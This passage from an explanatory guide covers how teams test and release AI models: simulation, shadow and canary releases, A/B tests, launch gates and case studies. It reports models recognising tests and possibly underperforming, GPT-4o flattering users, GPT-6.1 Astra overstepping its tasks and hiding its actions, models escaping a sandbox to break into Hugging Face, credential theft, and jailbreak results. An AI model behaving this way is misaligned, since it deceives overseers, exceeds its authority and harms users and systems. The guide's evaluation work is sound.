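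The imitation was poor until the researchers also gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the model lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

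The researchers had adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so another judge might find differences that this one missed. Convincing sessions could also give the wrong failure rate. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave better evidence, because it produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

### Forecasts from public data

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether such researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

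Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is accurate enough to suggest what to investigate, but not to settle a close decision. Outsiders also can't read the models' full reasoning, which some of the graders use. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

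WildChat's conversations came from users of older OpenAI models, so they may predict the behaviour of other companies' products less well. They are also ordinary chats, and the study did not test whether public data can predict how agents behave.

### When a model can recognise a test

Offline results predict production behaviour less well if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Such a model could, for example, deliberately underperform to hide what it can do.

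To measure how recognisable different tests were, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, including coding benchmarks and mathematics exams, the rate was between 98.9% and 100%. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py", seemed to explain most of the judgements about conventional evaluations. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled were requests for help with school assignments.

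This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it considers the possibility while working. To check for that, the researchers searched its written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of attempts in a set of 15 tests for scheming. Most of the 26.8% came from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.7%. They found no such statements in eight of the other tests.

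Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model could use to recognise a test. But a newer model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The shop can reduce this risk by building tests from real messages, with the same instructions and tools that the live system uses, and by asking a model to distinguish the test transcripts from real ones.

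### Why rare failures need other tests

Even a perfectly realistic sample can miss a rare failure. If a model fails with probability *p* on each prompt, its chance of passing all *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, or about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Random prompts with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million messages a day |
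|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

The test can't show whether the true number of failures is zero or as high as the figures in the last column. These bounds hold only if the prompts are a random sample of live traffic, so they don't apply to prompts that staff wrote.

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

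Grader errors make the problem worse. The shop's model grader misses 20% of bad replies, so 1,000 passes in a row would give an upper bound of about 0.37% instead of 0.3%. It also rejects 8% of good replies, which would produce about 80,000 false alarms per million replies. If real failures occurred once in 100,000 replies, even a grader that wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000 would raise about ten false alarms for every real failure. Staff would have to check the flagged replies by hand.

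A team can reach the same bound with fewer prompts by testing risky messages more heavily. Suppose the shop knows that one kind of harmful error can happen only in refund requests, which are 10% of its traffic. If 3,000 random refund requests produce no failure, the upper bound is 0.1% of refund requests, or 0.01% of all messages. Reaching the same bound with a random sample of all messages would take 30,000. The smaller sample isn't enough if the error can also happen in other messages.

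Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future versions of the simulation, but it would still miss failures that old conversations can't trigger. Someone attacking the shop's agent will also keep rewording a request until it works, so the failure rate on ordinary messages is a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed. Teams therefore need adversarial tests such as red teaming. They can't tell from a successful attack how often the failure will occur, but for an agent that can issue refunds, one method of attack that works may be enough to block the launch.

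## How do teams try a candidate on live traffic?

Teams usually expose a candidate to live traffic in stages, so that a fault they find early affects few users. The table lists the four main methods in order of exposure.

| Method | What users see | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Only the incumbent's outputs | Crashes, slow responses, disagreements between the models | How users react |
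| Canary release | The candidate's outputs, for a small share of traffic | Severe faults in real use | Small changes in users' behaviour |
| Interleaving | One list that mixes both models' results | Which ranker's results users choose | The effect of showing one ranker's whole list |
| A/B test | One model's outputs, with users assigned at random | The effect on complaints, sales and other results | Slow effects and rare harms |

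### Shadow deployment

A shadow deployment copies live requests to the candidate and logs its outputs. Teams can also use it to check a new software container or machine type for configuration errors and performance problems, as AWS's *Shadow tests* describes.

Uber has two ways to test a candidate on live traffic. One runs by default for supported models and checks for shifts in their predictions. The other lets a team choose the share of traffic and write its own checks, but takes more work to set up.

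If the shop's two routers disagree on 7% of held-out messages but 15% of live ones, either the live messages are different or the candidate is receiving different inputs, as happened at DoorDash. Staff can label some of the disagreements to find out which model is right. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020) describes a similar check on classifiers that decided when to send customers an automated answer. The team held the answers back and judged a sample of the decisions by hand. Within days, it knew how often the classifiers were right on live data and how many suitable cases they missed.

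Shadow runs are less informative for conversations, because the customer's next message responds to the current model's reply rather than the candidate's. If the candidate is an agent, the team also needs to block or simulate its tools, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, or both models might issue the same refund.

### A staged release of attack detectors

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* *Attacks*, describe how the technology company Cisco updates models that detect and block attacks on its customers' language models. An update may start blocking harmless requests that the old version allowed, which could stop a customer's product from working. Each release therefore takes from several days to weeks:

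1. Engineers install the new version beside the current one in a pre-production environment.
2. They run it on a curated set of prompts, and security analysts and the model's owners review where the two versions differ.
3. Analysts correct systematic errors with signatures, which are rules that match patterns in text.
4. Once the remaining errors are acceptable, the new version runs in production in shadow mode.
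5. The team studies what the new version flags. Where it can't use customers' prompts, it uses synthetic or previously captured ones.
6. Customers move to the new version gradually, and the old one stays available.

The gate is based on changes in three measures: the share of harmless prompts the detector flags (the false positive rate), the share of attacks it catches, and the share of all prompts it flags. The last needs no labels, so the team can measure it as soon as the shadow run starts.

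Small changes in the false positive rate matter because nearly all traffic is harmless. If customers send a million harmless prompts a day, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% blocks another 1,000 of them daily. Measuring such low rates requires very accurate labels. If staff wrongly label 0.5% of harmless prompts as attacks, their mistakes will outnumber the detector's false positives. Swanda and colleagues describe how such a release works, but they don't give the scores a candidate must reach or report how many bad releases the process has stopped, so their paper doesn't show how well it works.

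### Canary releases

A canary release can reveal a severe fault quickly. If 0.1% of requests normally fail and a fault raises this to 2%, the first 1,000 canary requests will produce about 20 failures instead of one. If the rate rises only to 0.12%, 1,000 requests are too few to reveal the change reliably. The team should compare the canary with the incumbent over the same hours, because failure rates can change during the day.

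Meta runs thousands of advertising experiments at once and checks each one before it reaches live traffic. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) describes an offline validator that tests the model's predictions, input features and use of computing resources, and can block the experiment. Experiments that pass start with a canary and then spread gradually, with health checks along the way.

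Changes to the software that runs a model need the same care. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the inference engine that Alibaba uses to run about 100 models on several kinds of hardware. Many models share its components, so a change made for one can break another.

When engineers change a shared component, they test existing configurations that depend on it. They choose which configurations to test based on the models, number formats and ways of dividing work between chips that the change affects. The tests compare outputs with reference answers and speed with the previous version's, and check that the engine releases memory correctly. They also confirm that every planned comparison finished, because a missing result could otherwise go unnoticed. The team runs broader tests before a production release.

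The new version then receives limited live traffic. Engineers compare its error rate, abnormal outputs, response times and resource use with those of the current version. If any of these is worse, they pause the rollout and may return to the previous version. This stage is necessary because, in Alibaba's experience, some bugs appear only under sustained traffic, on mixed hardware or across a large number of machines.

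A new model at Alibaba passes through six states. It starts as available, then has to match a reference implementation, meet speed targets, connect to the surrounding services, qualify for restricted traffic and sustain full production traffic.

Guo and colleagues followed one service through about 80 days of frequent updates. Its error rate fell and stayed below 0.01% on nearly all the later days. This is weak evidence that the release process reduced errors, because the updates also fixed bugs and there was no comparison group. The rate includes only failed requests, so a fluent but wrong answer would not raise it.

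### Interleaving

Teams can compare two rankers by showing each user results from both. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains how the accommodation website Airbnb does this. The table adapts the paper's example, using letters in place of the listings.

| Position | Incumbent's list | Candidate's list | List the user sees | Who gets credit |
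|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a | Incumbent |
| 2 | b | c | b | Candidate |
| 3 | c | a | c | Neither |
| 4 | d | f | d | Incumbent |
| 5 | e | g | f | Candidate |

The software takes the next unused listing from each ranker. If the two listings differ, as *a* and *b* do, both go into the list as a pair. A coin flip decides which ranker goes first in every pair, so neither benefits from better positions on average. The next unused listing is *c* for both rankers, so neither gets credit for it. If the user books *f*, that counts as a win for the candidate. Airbnb then counts how many users favoured each ranker.

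Interleaving needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic that an A/B test needed to detect the same effect. In one trial, Airbnb used a deliberately bad ranker that moved a random listing to the top. An A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion, while interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic. Interleaving is sensitive because the same person chooses between both models' results, which reduces the effect of differences between users, as in offline paired comparisons.

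At Airbnb, Zhang and colleagues compared 29 interleaving results with later A/B tests of the same rankers, some with minor adjustments. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their effect sizes had a correlation of 0.6. One ranker showed guests somewhat less appealing listings to serve another goal. It left bookings unchanged in the A/B test but lost clearly in interleaving, because users could see the existing ranker's more attractive listings beside its own. Airbnb therefore uses interleaving to choose candidates for A/B tests.

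Team-draft interleaving, another version of the method in which rankers take turns adding items, has a known bias. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves that its expected result can differ from the true difference in click rates. Teams still use it to compare several systems. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) tested five recommenders in all ten possible pairs on a live search site and corrected for making ten comparisons.

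The shop could interleave its product recommendations, but not its router's decisions or its written replies, because it has to send each customer to one team and give them one answer.

### A/B tests and how many users they need

An A/B test measures what happens when customers get only one of the models. The shop should randomly assign each customer to one model, so that nobody switches between models from one message to the next. *T-REX* (2026), which describes a grocery recommender at Amazon, also randomised by customer, because this gave more statistical power than randomising by session.

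Suppose 5.0% of customers complain after a reply from the incumbent, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 5.5%, or one more complaint for every 200 customers. A common rule of thumb gives the sample size for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real:

users in each group = 16 × complaint rate × (1 − complaint rate) ÷ difference²

This gives 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.005², or 30,400 users in each group. A fuller formula, which allows for the greater variation at 5.5%, gives about 31,200. By the same rule, detecting a rise to 6.0% would take 7,600 users per group, while a rise to 5.1% would take 760,000.

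If 4,000 new customers write to the shop each day and the shop splits them evenly, the test will take about 15 days. A canary with 5% of those customers would need about 85 days to detect the same rise. A canary that runs for a day or two without trouble therefore reveals little about complaints.

### Why checking early causes false alarms

If the shop checks the results every day and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, a false alarm becomes more likely. When the models are equally good, a single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, while ten evenly spaced checks have about a 19% chance of at least one.

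*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) points out that unlimited checking is certain to produce a false alarm eventually. Even with 10,000 observations, continuous checking can more than double the false alarm rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found that in simulated surveys with no real effect, checking an ordinary p-value after every ten respondents greatly increased false alarms, while a test designed for repeated checks kept the rate below 5%.

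Sequential tests account for the extra checks. One kind, which Johari and colleagues adapted for A/B tests, calculates the ratio of how well the data fit a range of possible effects to how well they fit no effect. If there is no effect, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can check as often as it likes and stop when it does.

In a group sequential test, the team instead plans a limited number of checks and sets a stricter significance threshold for each. One standard design with ten checks uses a p-value threshold of about 0.011 at each check. This suits teams with a deadline, because a test that allows unlimited checks is stricter than a two-week experiment needs.

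*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a group sequential test designed for Meta. Each day from day 5, the test estimates the chance that the experiment will succeed by its planned end. The experiment stops early if this chance is very high or very low, and otherwise runs to the end, where the usual test applies. The design also accounts for the many users who return each day, because their repeat data add less information than data from new users would.

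With the rule applied, about 2,000 of Meta's experiments averaged 8.0 days instead of 14, a reduction of 43%. The design allowed a 10% false alarm rate, looser than the usual 5%, and the study used only one business measure. The reduction also depends on teams stopping when they get the signal to stop, but Perini and colleagues found that people often wait for more data. If they ignore a signal to abandon a candidate, the candidate gets extra chances to pass by luck.

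Stopping early on a good result also exaggerates the gain, because a candidate is more likely to cross the threshold when chance has inflated its results. The shop should adjust the estimate before reporting how much the new model helped.

Automatic rollback rules have the same problem with repeated checks. A canary checked every minute will sometimes cross a limit by chance. A false alarm here only delays a launch, so the shop can accept more false alarms than in a test that approves a launch.

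### Measures that must not get worse

A candidate can improve its target measure but make others worse. Teams therefore choose guardrail measures, such as complaints, response times and refund costs, and set a margin for how much worse each may get. With a one-sided 5% test, the shop needs about 23,500 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the complaint rate, if the candidate is in fact as good as the current model.

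Stopping a test early can leave too little data to check the guardrails. If resolved requests improve enough to stop the test on day 5, the shop may not yet have tested enough customers to tell whether complaints have risen. It should set a minimum duration or sample size for the guardrails in advance, and stop sooner only for severe harm.

Some results also take time to arrive. Airbnb guests may search for several days before they book, so the company credits a booking to every search in the experiment that showed the booked listing. At the shop, a customer may not discover for a week that a refund went to the wrong card. The shop could count complaints within 14 days of each message and leave out customers who wrote less than 14 days ago. Otherwise, an early result would cover only the problems that customers notice quickly.

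A short test can miss slower effects too. Customers may try a new feature because it is new, or need time to learn where a changed model makes mistakes. Users may also like answers that are bad for them, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a GPT-4o update that had done well in an A/B test turned out to flatter people. To measure these effects, the shop can keep a small random group on the old model for several months after launch. *T-REX* instead used a statistical model to estimate long-term effects and found that the sales benefit lasted. Such estimates usually require stronger assumptions than a comparison of random groups.

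In some systems, the two groups affect each other. If the candidate sends too many messages to the returns team, customers in the incumbent's group will wait longer too. The A/B test will then understate the harm, so the shop should also watch the total length of each queue.

### How Anthropic served working models badly

A model can pass all its tests and still give bad answers because of the systems that run it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

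| Fault | Effect | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | From 5 August, about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% at the peak on 31 August |
| A wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Three models, for between four days and just over a week from 25 August |
| A change exposed a hidden compiler bug | The most likely next token sometimes disappeared from the choices | Claude Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to two other models |

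The rise to 16% followed a routine change in how the system spread requests between servers. Misrouted users tended to stay on the wrong servers, so some repeatedly got bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic says its evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first fault would also have been hard to find when it affected 0.8% of requests, because even if every affected answer had been wrong, the average score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. A test could have detected the fault more easily when it affected 16% of requests, but only if the test requests took the same route as customers' requests. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms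 on different hardware.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests and the plan to rely more on evaluations. A unit test comparing the fast method of choosing tokens with an exact one might have caught the compiler bug, although the bug appeared only under certain conditions.

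In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse again, this time because of three changes in the product around the model, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Dates | What went wrong | Why tests didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the product less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers |
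| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive | The bug needed an idle session, and an unrelated change to how reasoning is displayed hid it in most command-line sessions |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell | Several weeks of testing showed no regression |

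Anthropic found the effect of the last change only when it removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of those evaluations showed a 3% drop. The bug in the second change had gone unnoticed in code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff.

Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic had begun investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Keeping a random group of users on the old settings makes them easier to distinguish, because normal variation affects both groups. Anthropic now plans to run a broad test suite for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to gradually release any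 change that might reduce quality so that it has time to observe the effects.

### What a quick rollback requires

To roll back a release, a team needs the old version ready to serve. Cisco never edits a released detector. It installs each new version beside the old one, so rolling back only requires sending customers' requests to the old version again.

The saved version must include everything that affects the outputs: the model, its instructions, its settings and the software that runs it. Restoring an old model would not have fixed any of Anthropic's faults. Other programs must also work with the old version. If the shop's new router adds a furniture team and staff close the old queue for furniture messages, restoring the old router will send those messages to a queue that nobody reads.

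Someone must also be able to intervene before the team understands the fault. Guo and colleagues want operators to be able to redirect traffic by hand when automatic controls fail, and Meta has an emergency stop for its experiments. In September 2025, Anthropic reversed the token-selection change for Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the bug in that model.

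Teams need a dated record of every change, including changes to servers and routing. Complaints about Claude rose on 29 August 2025, the day a routine change sent more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had no clear way to connect the complaints with recent changes, and it didn't fix the routing until 4 September.

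## Who decides that a model is good enough and safe enough to ship?

By the end of testing, a team has dozens of results, and some usually conflict. The shop's candidate might route more messages correctly and answer faster, but do slightly worse on fraud complaints. The team can settle such conflicts with a rule it wrote before the tests, or people can weigh the results afterwards.

### Blocking and tracked evaluations

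A blocking evaluation stops the launch if the candidate fails it, while a tracked evaluation only informs the people who decide. The table shows how the shop might divide its tests for a model that also writes replies.

| Measure | Status | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Routing of fraud complaints | Blocking | The data must rule out a loss of more than 1 point |
| Planted personal details | Blocking | No leak in 1,000 attempts |
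| Response time | Blocking | 99% of requests finish within 2 seconds |
| Routing of Portuguese messages | Tracked | Staff investigate any drop, because the shop has only 40 examples |
| Tone of replies | Tracked | Staff read 50 replies and write down their impressions |

Tracking a test's results without letting them block a launch suits tests that are new or too small to give a clear answer. A team can't make every test a launch requirement, because few good candidates would pass them all. But nobody has to act on a bad score on a tracked test. The team can therefore give each tracked measure an owner, who has to write down before launch whether a decline matters and why.

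If a blocking evaluation has a clear pass mark, software can apply it without human review. Uber retrains many of its models daily and couldn't hold a meeting about each retrained model. A review meeting is worth the time when the shop switches to a different kind of model or gives an agent a new power, such as issuing refunds.

### Exceptions and conflicting results

Suppose the candidate narrowly fails the fraud test. Its lower bound is −1.2 points, the margin is 1 point, and the product manager wants to launch before Christmas. Staff could label more fraud complaints, which might settle the question. The shop could also launch the candidate but keep the incumbent for messages that mention fraud or a stolen card.

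If neither is practical, somebody may want to waive the failure. That decision should belong to the person who answers for any harm the model causes, such as the head of fraud prevention, and not to the manager with the deadline. The waiver should have a written reason and an end date, or it will become the normal standard.

Exceptions quickly weaken a launch gate. A non-inferiority test at the 5% level passes a harmful candidate at most 5% of the time. If reviewers waive one failure in five and can't tell which candidates are harmful, a harmful candidate launches up to 24% of the time (5% plus a fifth of the other 95%).

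Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders, who also run the business, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

When two measures conflict, a team can put a price on each. If the shop gets 4,000 messages a day, a gain of 0.8 points in accuracy means 32 fewer misrouted messages, which saves £48 a day if each costs £1.50 in staff time. If the candidate also misroutes two more fraud complaints a day, at £60 each, the extra £120 cost exceeds the saving and the shop should reject the candidate. The prices are debatable, but writing them down shows what the disagreement is about. For harms that the shop would not accept whatever the saving, such as leaking customers' addresses,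 a blocking test is simpler.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mistaken decision to launch a model update whose scores looked good. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please users. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

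The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The candidate then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
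|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

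The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-ups, which the update had rewarded the model for earning. A more flattering model would do better in both training and the test.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process didn't test for it. The company did test for deception and hallucination (inventing facts), but mostly tracked the results rather than using them to block a launch. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Decision-makers had to weigh the testers' vague concerns against good scores and apparently satisfied users. They launched the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

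The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

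OpenAI then made hallucination, deception, reliability and personality possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to acting on rough measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned, in some cases, an extra trial phase for users who volunteer to give feedback.

### Fixed rules or judgement?

People who want binding rules worry that pressure will sway the launch decision. By the time of a launch review, the team may have spent months on the candidate, and a competitor may be about to release its own model. People in that position can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a failed test, which a rule fixed in advance would not allow. Such a rule also lets a company calculate how often its decisions will be wrong, as Spotify does for its experiments. In the GPT-4o case, the people deciding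 used their judgement to override the testers.

But applying the existing rules more strictly would not have stopped the update, because nobody had written a test for sycophancy. Rules cover only the faults that somebody foresaw. They can also block a model because of a mistake in a test. A rule requiring 50% on CORE-Bench would have blocked Claude Opus 4.5, which first scored 42%, partly because of a faulty grader. A defender of rules can reply that the team should fix the test and rerun both models, rather than let reviewers ignore the score.

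A sensible compromise is to let people use their judgement to stop a launch, but not to override a failed test. Anyone with a serious concern can hold up a candidate that has passed every gate, while a candidate that fails a blocking test has to improve or wait until the team proves the test wrong. OpenAI's commitments after GPT-4o cover the first rule. The second would limit executives' freedom under the Preparedness Framework to reject advice.

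This compromise can delay a launch unnecessarily, because expert testers' hunches are sometimes wrong. The team can shorten the delay by turning a hunch into a test. If testers think a candidate is too agreeable, they can write 100 messages in which a user proposes a bad plan, and have the candidate and the incumbent reply to each. Suppose that only the candidate endorses the plan in 25 cases, and only the incumbent does in 6. McNemar's test gives (25 − 6)² ÷ 31, or 11.6, and a p-value below 0.001, which is strong evidence that the candidate is worse in this respect. A few people could do this in a day or two.

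### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, but in internal tests it went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports Jain's statement that the model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting its actions.

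An agent that makes a mistake and misreports it does more harm than either fault would alone. A user can restore files that an agent wrongly deleted if the agent reports the mistake. If it reports that everything went to plan, the user may not find out until the backups have expired.

The public accounts identify the two areas but give no scores, numbers of trials or pass marks. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's supported the decision, but said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

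Without scores, outsiders can't tell what kind of rule GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI may require each candidate to do at least as well as the incumbent, or it may have a fixed limit that GPT-6.1 exceeded. The difference matters because the incumbent, GPT-6 Astra, had scored zero on one of OpenAI's tests of out-of-scope actions. If candidates must match the incumbent, one failure in 1,000 attempts on a test like that would disqualify a model, just as 200 would.

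OpenAI doesn't stop a launch every time a model does worse on a safety measure. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra anyway. It said the evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, and it added monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. The decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI has not published a rule that explains why one decline stopped a launch and another led to extra safeguards.

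### Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built a new test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark the models had been running. Each task includes a honeypot, a decoy target outside the assignment. The test measures how often a model attacks the honeypot instead of doing the task.

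According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that announced the model, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that protect its products, so 48% is not the rate in normal use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, gives 56% for Sol on what appears to be the same test. Neither post explains the difference.

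The table shows some of OpenAI's other comparisons.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outcomes in computer tasks chosen to provoke them | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| The same tasks with automatic review of risky actions | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Hallucinations about the model's own abilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Refusals of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Serious flags in about 54,000 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

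The refusal figures come from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks it finds and uses them as regression tests, which favour the candidate model over earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains that attackers designed one fixed set of prompts to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly on it. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of that set from an attacking program it had not used in training.

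An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, a model that refuses 91.5% of attacks would withstand ten in a row 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also measures how often a model resists every attack in a series, using attackers that adapt to its answers. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. These results are for the model alone, and OpenAI's products have further defences.

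The system card has one example of the no-detected-harm rule. Astra did worse than Sol on hateful requests that combine text and images. OpenAI describes this regression as not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a serious decline.

The replayed coding tasks come from OpenAI's Deployment Simulation. The exact counts appear in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket. If each flag were independent and equally likely to go to either model, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur only about twice in 10,000 comparisons. Although Astra received fewer flags overall, it received more than Sol for searching for credentials such as passwords. In one serious case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

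### Why beating the incumbent isn't enough

A more capable model can misbehave less often and still do more harm, because expected harm also depends on how much damage each incident does and how much people use the model. Serious flags fell from 73 to 34, but expected harm would still rise if damage per incident multiplied by use grew to more than about 2.1 times its earlier level (73 ÷ 34).

Astra's abilities had grown by more than that on at least one measure. OpenAI built a test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The flaws had become public only recently, so Astra was unlikely to have seen them in training. Sol ran code of its choice on the target in 5.5% of attempts, and Astra did so in 39.0%. Damage doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to such scores, and safeguards can prevent much of it, but a comparison of misbehaviour rates can't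 settle the question.

For this reason, developers also set absolute thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, no matter how well it compares with the model it would replace.

OpenAI uses two levels. It doesn't release a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

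- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a high-level goal.

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. It had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws, but the company suspected that some of these flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built the newer test. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it turned previously unknown flaws into working attacks on both. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at launch.

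The threshold is absolute, but the decision still involves judgement because "sufficiently minimize" does not set a numerical limit. The framework sets out when OpenAI needs stronger safeguards, and the advisers and executives decide when those safeguards are strong enough. A model can also be dangerous for reasons other than its skill at a task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a separate risk, which it defines as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

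The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both named dangerous capabilities and called for stronger protection as models reached them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established whether the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule this out, so uncertainty counted against the model, as it does in a non-inferiority test.

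### OpenAI's three stages of release

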